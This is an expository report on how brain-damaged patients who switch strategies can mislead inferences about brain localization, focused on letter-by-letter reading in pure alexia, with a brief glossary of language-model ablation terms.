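# Strategy Substitution After Brain Damage and the Localization of Function

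## How a change of strategy misleads inference from brain damage

Strategy substitution occurs when a person with brain damage can no longer do a task by the usual route and regains some or all of the lost performance by using a different one. A route is a sequence of processing steps from a task's input to its answer. For instance, some people who can no longer read fluently after a stroke can still work out a word by naming its letters one by one. Researchers have long studied damaged brains to infer what each part of a healthy brain does, which they call localization, and a patient who reaches the right answers in an unusual way can mislead them.

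Inference from brain damage dates from the second half of the nineteenth century, when neurologists such as Carl Wernicke and Ludwig Lichtheim studied how speech and writing broke down after such damage and drew diagrams of what they took to be the components of the language system. In the history given by Caramazza and Coltheart (2006) in *Cognitive Neuropsychology twenty years on*, current models are more detailed versions of these diagrams, but the attempt to find a place in the brain for each component failed, and critics used that failure against the whole enterprise. The approach revived after the middle of the twentieth century as cognitive neuropsychology, which studies people with impairments to learn how the normal mind works. Some cognitive neuropsychologists are interested only in how the mind is organized, while others also want to know where in the brain each component is.

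### From a deficit to a function

A lesion is damage to part of the brain from a stroke, an injury, surgery or an experiment. In the simplest lesion study, a person with damage to one area does badly at a task, and the researcher infers that the area contributes to it. The deficit alone doesn't show how specific that contribution is. Davies (2010), in *Double Dissociation*, illustrates this with Karl Lashley's work on rats from around 1930. Lashley's rats lost a learned habit of telling brightnesses apart after damage to the area striata, the main visual area of the cortex, but not after damage to any other part of the cortex. They also lost the habit of running a maze after damage to the area striata, but destroying any other part of the cortex of equal size had the same effect. A researcher who had damaged only the area striata and tested only the maze would have found a real deficit, but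 it would have been a poor reason to localize maze running there.

Researchers can infer more from a dissociation, in which a patient does badly at one task and normally at another, but the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber pointed out in 1955 that this is still weak evidence. Damage to the temporal lobes, at the sides of the brain, impairs the ability to tell things apart by sight but may spare the ability to do so by touch. The temporal lobes might serve vision in particular, or visual discrimination might be the more fragile ability and suffer first from many kinds of damage. Teuber therefore asked for a double dissociation, in which one patient does normally on task I and badly on task II, and another patient, with a lesion elsewhere, shows the reverse. The greater fragility of one ability cannot explain both results.

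Real double dissociations are seldom so clean. *Wernicke's functional neuroanatomy model of language turns 150* discusses 30 patients with damage to the left arcuate fasciculus, a bundle of nerve fibers that connects language areas. One patient named 95% of pictures correctly but repeated only 60% of spoken words, while another named 28% of pictures and repeated every word. Across all 30 patients, however, naming and repetition rose and fell together, with a correlation of 0.73. The first patient may have had another route for naming that bypassed the damage, but a general bypass for naming would not explain that correlation. A researcher who proposes a second route can test its predictions against the other patients.

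Teuber held that "conclusive proof" of specificity requires double dissociation. Later neuropsychologists have mostly claimed less for it. Davies argues that the reasoning was always inference to the best explanation. On this view, researchers infer separate components because they explain the pattern better than the available alternatives do, and a new alternative, such as strategy substitution, can change the conclusion.

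### Caramazza's assumptions

Alfonso Caramazza set out the conditions under which these inferences work in *The logic of neuropsychological research and the problem of patient classification* (1984) and *On drawing inferences about the structure of normal cognitive systems* (1986). Fischer-Baum and Campana (2017), in *Neuroplasticity and the logic of cognitive neuropsychology*, list four assumptions. Functional modularity means that the mind consists of distinguishable components. Anatomical modularity means that local damage can impair one component and leave the others intact. Universality means that all healthy people have roughly the same components in the same arrangement. Caramazza calls the fourth assumption transparency, but this report uses Max Coltheart's term, subtractivity. It means that a damaged mind is the normal mind minus some parts, with nothing new added.

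If a model of some ability has n components and m pathways between them, and damage can affect each one independently, there are 2^(m+n) possible patterns of damage. Ten components and ten pathways allow 1,048,576 patterns. Caramazza and Coltheart conclude that two patients will almost never have the same impairment, which is why researchers in the field prefer studies of single patients to group averages. Researchers can still compare patients because they assume universality, meaning that all the patients started with the same system.

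Subtractivity is an assumption about how brain damage changes the cognitive system. In Coltheart's formulation, damage can impair or delete boxes and arrows in the diagram of the mind but cannot add new ones. Under this assumption, no patient reads with a component that healthy readers lack, and the surviving parts are not rearranged wholesale but go on working as before, as far as the loss of the damaged parts allows. Caramazza recognized in 1984 that if the assumption were false, the surviving parts would do the old task in a new way, and the patient's performance would have no bearing on normal cognition.

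### What counts as strategy substitution

A change of strategy misleads inference from brain damage only when a second route to the answer exists, the patient switches to it because the first route fails, and the switch at least partly restores performance.

Strategy substitution requires a second way to do a task, and reading aloud has one. *Simulating lesion-dependent functional recovery mechanisms* describes how a reader can pronounce a regularly spelled word either by recognizing it whole or by applying learned rules that turn spelling into sound. If whole-word recognition fails, the reader can still use the rules. Neuroscientists call it degeneracy when different systems can produce the same output. Degeneracy also occurs without damage, since healthy people differ in how they do a task. According to *Interpreting and Utilising Intersubject Variability in Brain Function*, imaging studies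 have repeatedly found different patterns of brain activity in people who relied on different strategies and scored about the same. A healthy reader who prefers to sound words out is therefore not an example of substitution, because that reader did not switch after another method failed.

Spared function can produce the same score as a change of strategy, but with spared function the usual route still works after the damage, perhaps because the lesion missed it or destroyed only part of it. Practice may then strengthen what remains. The difference between restoring the old way of doing something and finding another is unusually easy to see in motor rehabilitation. *Accounting for the valley of recovery during post-stroke rehabilitation training* describes macaques with damage to the part of the motor cortex that controls the fingers. When the monkeys began to retrieve food again, they bent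 and stretched only the index finger and kept the thumb flexed. They later recovered the normal precision grip, which uses the thumb and index finger together, and their success rate dropped markedly during the changeover. A tally of retrieved food would show improvement, a dip and more improvement, but one has to watch the monkeys' fingers to see that they used two different grips.

A third possibility is that the brain physically rewires itself, though whether this happens at all is an open question. In *Against cortical reorganisation*, Makin and Krakauer (2023) deny that spared tissue takes on a new job after injury, although they acknowledge that most neuroscientists accept the idea. One of their examples comes from the mouse cortex, where each whisker has its own small patch of cells, called a barrel. After a stroke destroyed one barrel, the neighboring barrels did not gain cells tuned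 to the lost whisker. They already contained some, and these cells responded more strongly only when the experimenters plucked the other whiskers, forcing the mouse to rely on that one. An experiment on newborn ferrets is harder for Makin and Krakauer to explain. Surgeons redirected input from the eye to the hearing pathway, and the auditory cortex developed a map of visual orientations. Destroying that cortex later abolished the animals' ability to detect light with the pathway. Makin and Krakauer answer that detecting a signal is a generic operation that the auditory cortex could perform anyway. If they are right, recovery always draws on capacities that existed before the injury, and a researcher who sees a good score mainly has to decide whether it reflects spared function or substitution.

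### Three wrong conclusions

A normal test score after a brain lesion does not prove that the task never needed the damaged area. Price and Friston (2002) explain in *Degeneracy and cognitive anatomy* that when several systems are each sufficient for a task, damage to one of them may leave performance unimpaired. Imaging healthy people does not settle the question either if more than one of these systems is active at once. Price and Friston recommend alternating between lesion evidence and imaging of both healthy and damaged brains.

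A change of strategy can make a surviving brain area more active in a patient than in healthy people, which may lead researchers to conclude that the area normally performs the lost function or has taken it over. Fischer-Baum and Campana explain such activity as compensatory masquerade, an idea they take from the neuropsychologist Jordan Grafman. The area does what it always did, but the patient now relies on it more. Greater activity need not even mean that the area is helping. In a 2005 study by Margaret Naeser and colleagues, people with aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage, got better at naming pictures when magnetic stimulation disrupted an active area in the undamaged hemisphere. Other patients, however, recovered some language and lost it again when a second stroke hit the other side of the brain, so they had evidently been relying on that side. Their relapse does not show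 whether the tissue there had acquired a new function or had been supporting an alternative route that already existed.

Researchers can also misinterpret a patient's errors. Neuropsychologists routinely infer the structure of the normal system from the errors it makes when damaged, assuming that the errors come from what remains of its usual route. But when a patient uses a substitute route, the errors reflect how the substitute works. For example, if someone who reads by naming letters one by one mistakes a single letter and so reports the wrong word, the error provides evidence about letter-by-letter reading but little about how fluent readers recognize words.

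Substitution alone can produce a double dissociation. Chater (2003), in *How much can we learn from double dissociations?*, imagines two tasks, writing on a blackboard and picking fruit, that people normally do standing up and with the right hand. A person who injures the right hand can no longer write properly but can pick fruit with the left. A person who injures the legs can write from a chair but is very poor at picking fruit. Both tasks use the hand and the legs, and they differ only in which of these can be replaced. An observer who could not see bodies might still conclude that writing depends on the hand and picking fruit on the legs.

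### An invented example with two routes

Suppose, with invented numbers, that healthy readers have two routes for recognizing words. The direct route runs through a brain area X and takes 600 milliseconds, whatever the word's length. The serial route bypasses X and works through the letters in order, taking 400 milliseconds plus 500 for each letter. Both routes give the right word about 97% of the time. A stroke then destroys X in one reader, who falls back on the serial route.

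| Letters in the word | Direct route | Serial route | Accuracy of either route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 600 ms | 1,900 ms | about 97% |
| 5 | 600 ms | 2,900 ms | about 97% |
| 7 | 600 ms | 3,900 ms | about 97% |
| 9 | 600 ms | 4,900 ms | about 97% |

On a list of 200 words with no time limit, the healthy reader and the patient will each get about 194 right. A longer list would not distinguish them, because the two routes are equally accurate and the test records only accuracy. From these scores alone, the researcher would report that X plays no part in reading. Measuring reading times reveals the lesion. The patient needs an extra 500 milliseconds for every additional letter, while the healthy reader needs no extra time. Researchers call this extra time per letter the word length effect. A time limit would work nearly as well. With two seconds per word, the patient could still finish three-letter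 words but would run out of time on four-letter words, which take 2,400 milliseconds.

Slowness alone would be a poorer clue. Another patient might have a weakened direct route that takes 1,400 milliseconds to read any word. This patient would read two-letter words exactly as slowly as the patient who reads serially. Only longer words would distinguish them, because the serial reader would slow down with each added letter while the weakened direct route would still take 1,400 milliseconds for nine letters. The researcher therefore has to vary something that affects the two routes differently, which requires some idea beforehand of what the other route might be.

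The serial route does not affect the healthy reader's results, because the direct route finishes first even on a one-letter word, taking 600 milliseconds against the serial route's 900. The patient's results show that X is necessary for recognizing a word in a time that does not grow with its length, and that reading accurately but slowly is possible without X. The patient's 500 milliseconds per letter does not show that everyone reads letter by letter. If the researcher then scans the patient and finds activity in an area that serves the serial route, that activity does not show that the area is where word recognition normally takes place.

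Some researchers have drawn a pessimistic conclusion from degeneracy, the ability of different systems to support the same behavior. *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* reports that brain mappers had hoped to identify areas both necessary and sufficient for a given task, but had to face the possibility that no such area exists for any behavior. That conclusion depends largely on how finely one describes the behavior. Several systems may be able to read a word correctly, while perhaps only one can read a nine-letter word in 600 milliseconds. In a real patient, though, reading times alone could not show that another system had taken over, because a steep increase in reading time with word length might also arise if damage had made the usual route sensitive to length.

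### The dispute over subtractivity

Coltheart (2017), in *The assumptions of cognitive neuropsychology*, reviewed Caramazza's assumptions some thirty years after their publication and concluded that all of them remain defensible. By then, critics had emphasized the evidence that brains change after injury. Fischer-Baum and Campana think this evidence does not refute subtractivity, one of those assumptions. Subtractivity is a claim about cognitive mechanisms, and a change in which tissue becomes active does not show that the patient's mind works in a new way. To refute the assumption, a critic would have to show that the reorganized brain carries out functions substantially different from those of healthy people.

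They distinguish four possible outcomes. In simple subtraction, the function of the damaged area is lost and the other areas work as before. In no-cost takeover, another area performs the lost function without getting worse at its own. In zero-sum takeover, that area performs the lost function but gets worse at its original one. In the fourth outcome, the surviving areas might begin to process information in a way found in no healthy brain, and only this outcome clearly violates subtractivity. Both kinds of takeover leave theories of the mind unaffected but make localization unreliable. After a no-cost takeover, patients without the area still have the function, so the area looks unnecessary for it. After a zero-sum takeover, damage to one area impairs another area's original function, and a researcher may wrongly assign that function to the damaged area.

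Fischer-Baum and Campana classify a patient who falls back on an existing alternative route as a case of simple subtraction, where they see no problem for localization. That seems too generous, because if the alternative is good enough to produce a normal score, a study that matches lesions to scores will miss the damaged area, just as it would after a takeover. They half acknowledge this when they suggest that, where several regions support a function, researchers should use statistical methods that consider many damaged areas together. Such methods could show that performance collapses only when two particular areas are both gone, but they need enough patients with both lesions, and it would often be easier to use a better measure of performance.

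Fischer-Baum and Campana also make a pragmatic argument that conclusions drawn from patients have repeatedly agreed with evidence from other methods, which would be surprising if brain damage commonly created new kinds of mind. *Anatomical Modularity of Verbal Working Memory?* describes one such case, a patient known as JB, who had a selective deficit of short-term memory and whose behavior and anatomy both fitted a separate store for the sounds of words. The paper claims that the logic of subtraction works "at least in the domain of phonological short-term memory", and that modest scope is about right. Such agreement supports the theories that researchers have checked, but it is weaker support for the claim that any particular patient did a particular test in the usual way.

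The critics' most general point still holds. Glymour (1994) argued in *On the Methods of Cognitive Neuropsychology* that what we can learn about the mind from patients depends largely on the assumptions we make in advance, and that the methods have limits even if those assumptions are true. Chater gives the example of two tasks that share all their machinery except for one tiny component each. Damage to those components would produce an arbitrarily extreme double dissociation, but it would be a mistake to infer two separate systems. Similarly, one person may be allergic to prawns but not peanuts, and another to peanuts but not prawns, yet both foods pass through the same digestive system. An earlier paper by Chater and Ganis (1991) also concluded that a double dissociation implies little about the underlying structure. Davies, too, rejects any automatic step from dissociation to separate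 components, so he and Chater disagree less than their titles suggest. Both would judge each case by comparing the rival explanations.

Martha Farah raised a more fundamental objection in a 1994 critique of what she called the locality assumption. She questioned whether the brain or the mind is as modular as neuropsychologists suppose. If the parts of the brain interact closely, damage to one changes how the others work, and a patient's deficit no longer points to a single missing component. That would be a problem for inference from lesions even in patients who had not adopted a new strategy.

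In *Précis of From neuropsychology to mental structure*, a summary of his 1988 book, Shallice (1991) counts reorganization of function among the artifacts that can mislead single-patient studies, and recommends strong and classical dissociations as protection. In a classical dissociation, the patient performs one task normally and another far below normal. In a strong dissociation, the patient is impaired on both tasks, but much more on one. These patterns guard against some mistakes, such as reading too much into small differences in difficulty. They offer little protection against substitution, because the normal score that makes a dissociation classical may itself come from a substitute strategy.

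Davies thinks that falling back on a route healthy people also possess does not by itself violate subtractivity, since a compensatory strategy may only use intact components in a new way. Healthy readers can name letters and can recognize a word that someone spells out to them, so a patient who reads by combining these abilities has added no new component. Coltheart's formulation also forbids new connections between components, so a strategy that needed a connection healthy people lack would be a doubtful case, and researchers would have to produce evidence of that connection. Otherwise, all four assumptions can be true of a patient whose score misleads researchers, because the assumptions limit which components a damaged mind can contain but do not determine which ones the patient used.

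### Terms for language models

Researchers can also put lesions into artificial networks. A language model is a program that continues a text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. In an ablation, researchers disable one of its components, such as an attention head, which copies information from earlier positions in the text to the current one, and observe what changes. They usually keep the model's weights, the numbers set by training that determine its behavior, frozen so that the model cannot relearn what it has lost. Any recovery must then come from what the network already contains. Later components may make up for the missing one while the model computes a single token, which researchers call self-repair. The model may also write intermediate steps before its final answer, called a chain of thought, and so reach an answer that it can no longer produce in one step.

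## Letter-by-letter reading in pure alexia

Pure alexia is the loss of fluent reading after brain damage in people who can still write and speak almost normally. The French neurologist Jules Dejerine gave the classic description in 1892 and called the condition pure word blindness. His patient, a retired merchant known as Monsieur C., discovered in 1887 that he could no longer read. He could still write fluently but could not read back what he had written. He saw letters well enough to compare their shapes to familiar objects, but he could name them only by tracing their outlines with his hand.

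Unlike Monsieur C., many later patients can name single letters by sight, and they use this ability to work out words. Bormann, Wolfer and colleagues (2014) explain in *An Eye Movement Study on the Role of the Visual Field Defect* that the damage usually affects the left fusiform gyrus, a fold on the underside of the brain. They cite a review in which more than 90% of patients had also lost part of the right half of their visual field. Researchers often use the terms "pure alexia" and "letter-by-letter reading" interchangeably, but "pure alexia" describes what a patient has lost and kept, while "letter-by-letter reading" describes the strategy the patient is supposed to have adopted. Using "letter-by-letter reading" as a diagnosis therefore assumes an explanation of the patient's slow reading that researchers still dispute.

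### How a patient reads one word

Bormann and colleagues tested four German patients, one of whom, a 69-year-old engineer known as DN, did much of his reading aloud. Given the word "catalogue", he began with "ca", went on to "cata", slipped to "cala", reached "catal" and tried "calatog". He started over three more times before saying the whole word. DN was building the word up from the left, checking each fragment and starting again when one didn't lead to the word. Other patients with pure alexia name every letter aloud and then put the word together. The other three patients in the study, DH, MR and SE, usually sat in silence before saying the word, in one example for 8.5 seconds. They reported that they also had to deal with the letters individually.

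An accuracy score alone would not reveal DH's letter-by-letter reading. In one experiment with words of three to nine letters, DH made no errors, while nine healthy people of about the same age made 0.3 on average. But DH took 5.8 seconds per word and they took 0.9. A general loss of language cannot explain the slowness, because DH could also write 67 of 75 dictated words correctly and repeat 72 of them. When DH did misread a word, the mistake usually fit letter-by-letter reading better than normal reading. DH once read the German word *Held* (hero) as *Helm* (helmet), and *Konzert* as *Konzept*. Both errors changed one letter near the end, which Bormann and colleagues take as a sign that the missing right half of DH's visual field adds to the problem.

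### The time each letter adds

Researchers measure the word length effect by timing how long a person takes to start saying words of different lengths. In *The eye movements of pure alexic patients during reading and nonreading tasks*, Behrmann, Shomstein and colleagues (2001) mention published values of one to three seconds per letter for some patients. Ablinger, Huber and colleagues (2012) give a range of 500 to 3,000 milliseconds in *Recovery in a letter-by-letter reader*. These values describe very slow readers, but some cases are milder. A patient known as DS needed only 108 more milliseconds per letter.

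The six patients below read words of three, five and seven letters. All times are in milliseconds.

| Reader | Three letters | Five letters | Seven letters | Extra time per letter | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SE | 1,886 | 2,756 | 3,258 | 343 | Bormann and colleagues |
| MR | 3,568 | 4,962 | 6,143 | 644 | Bormann and colleagues |
| DH | 5,642 | 9,220 | 9,670 | 1,007 | Bormann and colleagues |
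| DN | 2,258 | 5,075 | 8,269 | 1,503 | Bormann and colleagues |
| DM | 2,303 | 4,540 | 5,147 | 711 | Behrmann and colleagues |
| PC | 3,875 | 4,429 | 7,645 | 943 | Behrmann and colleagues |
| Five healthy readers | 473 | 477 | 492 | 5 | Bormann and colleagues |
| Two healthy readers | 533 | 563 | 580 | 12 | Behrmann and colleagues |

The gap between patients and healthy readers is large enough to see without statistics. However, the patients' times are less regular than the single figure per letter suggests. DH took 3,578 milliseconds longer on five-letter words than on three-letter words, but only 450 milliseconds longer on seven-letter words than on five-letter words. PC showed the reverse, with a small increase followed by one of more than three seconds. A reader who spent a fixed time on every letter would show equal increases. Some of the unevenness is surely noise, since Bormann and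 colleagues used only 25 words of each length, but it would also arise if some letters or words were harder than others.

Clinicians also need to separate pure alexia from hemianopic dyslexia, the milder slowing of reading that follows loss of the right visual field alone (right hemianopia). According to *The word-length effect in reading*, a review of the literature, computer simulations suggest 160 milliseconds per letter as the dividing line, which would misclassify DS. The review also notes that the length effect grows disproportionately as a patient's average reading time rises, shrinks as children learn to read, and stays large in people with developmental dyslexia. A steep slope is therefore a good sign that reading is inefficient, but several conditions can produce one.

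### Why the slope became evidence of a strategy

In 1982, Karalyn Patterson and Janice Kay helped establish the standard interpretation of letter-by-letter reading, treating it as a psychological syndrome with its own mechanism. They proposed that letters could reach the patient's stored knowledge of words only one at a time. Healthy readers take about as long to read a seven-letter word as a three-letter one, which suggests that they process the letters in parallel. If patients need an extra second for each letter, the natural conclusion is that they process the letters one after another.

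A steady increase in reading time with word length doesn't by itself show that a reader processes letters one at a time, because a reader who processes them all at once could produce the same increase. Suppose, with invented numbers, that such a reader has a fixed processing capacity to divide among the letters. One letter that gets the whole capacity takes 500 milliseconds. Three letters get a third each and take 1,500 milliseconds, and seven get a seventh each and take 3,500. The reader identifies the word once all its letters are processed, so each additional letter adds 500 milliseconds, just as it would for a reader who processed them in order.

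In papers of 1992 and 1995, Cathy Price and Glyn Humphreys argued from work with patients that different deficits, and different ways of compensating for them, can lead to the same length effect. Their 1995 study found that changing the spacing between letters had contrasting effects in alexia. Wider gaps make it easier to pick out one letter but harder to take in several together, so two patients with similar length effects who respond differently to the gaps are unlikely to be reading in the same way.

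In 2005, *Psychological Science* published two papers back to back that reached opposite conclusions on this question. In *Letter-by-Letter Acquired Dyslexia Is Due to the Serial Encoding of Letters*, Keith Rayner and Rebecca Johnson compared one patient with healthy readers who could see only the letter they were looking at, which forced them to read letter by letter. The healthy readers' results were remarkably similar to the patient's. Earlier experiments by Rayner and others had found much the same. When people could see only a few letters at a time, they reported spelling out the words, and they read about 90% of them correctly but with many more eye movements. These experiments show that serial reading is enough to produce the patients' pattern, but they do not rule out other causes.

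In the other paper, *How to Make the Word Length Effect Disappear in Letter-by-Letter Dyslexia*, Daniel Fiset, Martin Arguin and colleagues tested seven patients. They manipulated letter confusability, which is how easily people mistake a letter for others when they see it badly. E and F, for instance, are easier to confuse than E and O. Longer words normally have a higher total confusability because they have more letters, so Fiset and colleagues chose words of different lengths with the same total. To take invented values, a three-letter word whose letters each score 0.6 and a six-letter word whose letters each score 0.3 both total 1.8. When they matched words in this way, the length effect disappeared.

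The result rules out the simplest serial account, because a reader who spent the same time on every letter would still have been slower on the longer words. But patients could be reading one letter at a time and taking longer over the confusable ones, in which case six easy letters might take as long as three hard ones. According to Chang, Furber and Welbourne's *Modelling normal and impaired letter recognition* (2012), Fiset's group tested this possibility by asking patients to identify individual letters, both alone and inside a word. Confusability made no difference in either case. It slowed the patients only when they were trying to recognize words, and Fiset and colleagues concluded that the patients still process letters in parallel, though poorly. Their argument depends on finding no difference in a task that many patients find easy. DM and PC got 90% and 100% of letters right when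 they saw each one for only 17 milliseconds, and a small effect of confusability would be difficult to detect on so easy a task.

Chang and colleagues trained an artificial neural network to recognize 1,033 images of single letters in different fonts and sizes. When they degraded the images until the network got half of them right, it confused the same kinds of letters that people do. An error score summed from the network's output accounted for 47% of the variation in patients' reading times, more than the number of letters did. This is good evidence that the difficulty of seeing letters matters, but weaker evidence about whether patients see them together. The network only recognized one letter at a time, and a score summed over single letters would also fit a patient who reads letters one by one and spends longer on the hard ones.

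Better evidence for parallel processing comes from words with many neighbors, which are words that differ by one letter, such as "cot" and "car" for "cat". Arguin and Daniel Bub report in *Parallel processing blocked by letter similarity in letter by letter dyslexia* (2005) that three patients recognized words with many neighbors more easily, but only if the letters were not easily confused with others. Arguin and Bub argue that neighbors can help only someone who is processing several letters at once. Another patient, LH, had shown the same pattern with whole words, but when the letters appeared on the screen one at a time from left to right, neighbors no longer helped him and confusable letters no longer hurt. Evidently he had not been reading whole words purely one letter at a time.

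On this view, patients begin as healthy readers do, by trying to take in the letters together. Similar letters interfere with one another, so the patient cannot pick out the word and goes through it letter by letter to avoid the confusion. Serial reading does occur, but as a response to a visual problem that also slows reading directly. The length effect can therefore reflect both the visual problem and the serial strategy, in proportions that may differ between patients.

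### What the eyes add to the reading times

During reading, the eyes make a series of pauses, called fixations, separated by quick jumps, called saccades. Recording these movements lets researchers trace what happens between the appearance of a word and the response. If two patients both take four seconds to read a word, one might have stared at its middle while the other looked at every letter twice.

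Behrmann and colleagues recorded DM and PC as they read two paragraphs aloud. Both women had right hemianopia after surgery for brain tumors. The researchers compared them with seven healthy readers and with four patients who had lost half of their visual field but did not read letter by letter. DM and PC took 31 seconds per sentence, and the healthy readers took 4. On words of up to eight letters, the two women made 5.4 fixations per word, compared with 1.3 for the healthy readers and 1.6 for the patients with hemianopia alone. They also jumped backward more often. Their fixations rose from 1.5 on one-letter words to 8.5 on eight-letter words, increasing by about 1.8 per letter up to five letters and then leveling off. The text contained only five seven-letter words and five eight-letter words, so the leveling off may not be meaningful.

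A separate task checked whether DM and PC had abnormal eye movements in general. They had to find 20 copies of the letter A scattered among 64 other letters. DM found 17 and PC found 19, while healthy people found 18.3 on average. The patients' eye movements were broadly like those of healthy people in this task, and their difficulty appeared when they had to read.

All four of Behrmann and colleagues' comparison patients with hemianopia alone had lost the left half of their visual field, whereas DM and PC had lost the right half, where a reader of English finds the next letters. This mismatch weakened the comparison but was hard to avoid. *About the role of visual field defects in pure alexia* (2009), by Tobias Pflugshaupt and colleagues, addressed the problem by comparing six patients with pure alexia and six patients with hemianopic dyslexia who had similar losses on the right. The lost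 field largely determined how far the eyes jumped to the right, but it had little to do with the steep rise in the number of fixations and in viewing time as words got longer.

Bormann and colleagues simulated the field defect in nine healthy volunteers with a white mask that followed their gaze. The mask hid everything to the right of the gaze for six of them and a smaller region for the other three, who served as a comparison for DN, whose defect was unusual. The mask slowed the volunteers from 873 to 1,601 milliseconds per word, while the four patients averaged 4,900. The volunteers made 3.7 fixations per word with the mask. The patients made 11.4, or roughly two per letter, since the words had about five letters. Individual fixations were not longer in the patients than in the volunteers overall, and DN's were shorter, so the patients were slow mainly because they made more fixations.

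In a second experiment, the words appeared to the left of the starting point, in the half of the visual field the patients could still see. The volunteers took as long to read four-letter words as six-letter words, with or without the mask. SE took 350 milliseconds longer to read the six-letter words, and DN took nearly 3,400 milliseconds longer and made 22.5 fixations instead of 10.8. The increases for SE and DH were not statistically significant, because their times varied so much from word to word. Still, losing the right visual field does not make a healthy reader read letter by letter.

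Bormann and colleagues also tried to measure the serial strategy by counting what share of saccades went to the very next letter. In the second experiment, the share was 37% for the patients and 17% for the volunteers with the mask. They call this the first direct operational measure of letter-by-letter reading. It is less decisive than it seems, because the same volunteers had sent 33% of their saccades to the next letter in the first experiment, without the mask. But healthy readers make so few saccades that a third of them is less than one per word, while 37% of a patient's saccades is four or five. The number of these saccades therefore separates the groups better than the percentage does.

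The four patients differed in where they looked within a word. Healthy readers looked most at the beginning, probably because the first letters narrow down what the word can be. SE, the fastest patient, did the same, and MR concentrated heavily on the first letter. DH looked about equally at every position, and DN looked more often at the later ones. This variation suggests that serial reading is not one fixed procedure.

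Ablinger and colleagues list four procedures that letter-by-letter readers might be using. In the "typewriter" strategy, the reader's eyes move through the word in letter-sized steps and, if the reader hasn't identified the word, make one long jump back to the start. In "local clustering," the reader groups neighboring letters, and the eyes zigzag with many short backward jumps. A "holistic" reader starts with small steps but increasingly looks near the middle of the word, as healthy readers do. A "lexical guessing" reader stops early and often says a wrong word that looks similar. All four could produce long reading times and, apart from the guesser's mistakes, similar accuracy.

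Ablinger and colleagues followed one patient, FH, and tested him 15 and 30 months after his strokes. FH had also had severe aphasia, so he is not a pure case. His reading improved significantly between the tests, but his eye movements did not become more normal. His eyes landed anywhere from the far left of the word to its extreme right, with many small jumps back and very few long ones, which matches local clustering. This pattern was stronger at the second test. FH was getting better at the substitute strategy, though reading times alone would have suggested that he was recovering his old way of reading. They suspect that this may make it harder for him to return to normal reading.

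### What remains of whole-word reading

If patients only assembled words from a list of letters, it should matter little whether the letters form a familiar word until the assembly is finished. The word superiority effect can test this. An experimenter flashes a string of letters, covers it, and asks which of two letters stood at a given position. Healthy people do better if the string was a word than if it was a meaningless string or a single letter. In the most careful version, both answers make a word, such as "d" or "k" after "wor", so guessing a likely word doesn't help. Because the display is too short for anyone to go through the letters in order, a patient who still shows the effect must have taken in several letters at once and drawn on stored knowledge of words.

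Earlier reports found the effect in some patients but not in others. Bormann and colleagues cite a study by Randi Starrfelt and colleagues in which all four patients processed words better than nonwords, but this advantage was related to how much of the visual field they had lost. Differences in how much patients could see may therefore explain part of the disagreement between reports, and a patient who fails the test may retain some parallel reading.

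Word frequency gives clearer results. DM and PC made only 0.5 more fixations on rare short words than on common short ones, but 3.5 more on rare long words than on common long ones. For healthy readers, the differences were 0.5 for short words and 0.3 for long words. The two patients also made more fixations on words for things that are hard to picture. Stored knowledge of words was therefore helping DM and PC long before they had identified all the letters.

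Marlene Behrmann, David Plaut and their colleague Nelson built their interactive account on findings of this kind in 1998. They reviewed 57 published cases and found that almost all the patients had some impairment in early visual processing, but that knowledge of words and their meanings still affected how they read. They also tested seven patients themselves. Until then, the two main explanations had seemed incompatible. The "peripheral" account places the damage early, in the perception of letters, and does not easily explain why word frequency affects reading. The "central" account places it later, where written forms connect with sounds and meanings, which makes it hard to explain why patients struggle with similar-looking letters.

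The interactive account starts from a model of normal reading in which letters activate words and words in turn support their letters, without either step waiting for the other to finish. The 2001 paper sets out what happens after damage:

1. The damaged visual system activates the letters of a word only weakly.
2. This weak signal still spreads to stored words and meanings, and the correct word gets somewhat more of it than its competitors, but too little for the patient to recognize it.
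3. The patient goes through the letters one by one, with the eyes or with attention alone, to strengthen the signal from each.
4. Meanwhile the partly active words feed support back to the letters, and common words feed back more of it.
5. A long word takes longer to go through, so this support has more time to act, and frequency matters more for long words than for short ones.

Plaut had earlier built a neural network that could look at a word again when it had trouble pronouncing it. Adding noise to its letter input reduced its accuracy from 99.3% to 90% and raised its fixations per word from 1.3 to 2.2. Each letter added 0.49 fixations instead of 0.18, and rarity hurt the network's performance more when words were long. So damage at the level of letters is enough to produce the combination of effects that DM and PC showed. However, the network's numbers are much smaller than theirs, and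 it read isolated words while they read paragraphs.

Behrmann and colleagues think the eye movements favor the peripheral account, because a patient with intact letter perception should move the eyes normally. This is the weaker part of their case. They concede that central accounts make no clear prediction, and a reader who sees every letter but can't identify the word might well look again. Their argument from frequency also has a rival explanation, since someone who spells out a word can guess it sooner if it is common, and guessing skips more letters in a long word. The test with LH counts against that explanation, at least for LH, because the benefits of frequency and neighbors disappeared when the letters arrived one at a time, even though he could have guessed just as well.

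### How far behavior can settle the question

The most informative behavioral test compares how the same patient reads words shown whole and words shown one letter at a time. A patient who already reads strictly letter by letter should show the same effects of frequency, neighbors and confusable letters in both conditions. If the effects differ, as LH's did, the patient was using several letters at once when the words were shown whole. Matching words for confusability helps show how much of the slope comes from letters that are hard to tell apart. Together, the two tests could distinguish patients with similar reading times and accuracy, but researchers have used them with only a handful of people.

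Eye-movement recordings show the order in which a patient looks at the letters, but not which letters the patient takes in during each fixation. A patient might fixate every letter and still take in its neighbors, or might move attention along the word without moving the eyes, in which case the recording would show no serial pattern. DH, MR and SE all said that they went through the letters individually, which is some evidence of serial reading, but people can describe a deliberate effort more easily than any parallel processing that accompanies it.

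As in the invented example with two routes, the damage removed fast recognition of long words but left accurate reading possible. We cannot tell from the patients' behavior whether their slow reading depends on surviving parts of the damaged system or on other areas. The interactive account is compatible with both possibilities because it describes how signals strengthen one another without specifying which tissue carries them.

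## Which brain areas read after pure alexia

The damage in pure alexia usually affects the left fusiform gyrus, part of the left ventral occipitotemporal cortex, a strip that runs from the visual areas at the back of the brain into the temporal lobe. This strip includes the visual word form area, a small region around a groove called the occipitotemporal sulcus. Laurent Cohen, Stanislas Dehaene and their colleagues think that this area identifies the letters in a string, whatever their size, position, case or font, and sends the result to areas that deal with sound and meaning. Others, including Cathy Price, think that recognizing a word depends on signals passing back and forth among many areas, and that the visual word form area is an important junction for these signals.

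The lesion evidence for the word form area looks strong. Cohen's group found that the damage critical for pure alexia coincides closely with the region that words activate in scans of healthy readers. *About the role of visual field defects in pure alexia* also links the disorder to regions that include the area's usual center.

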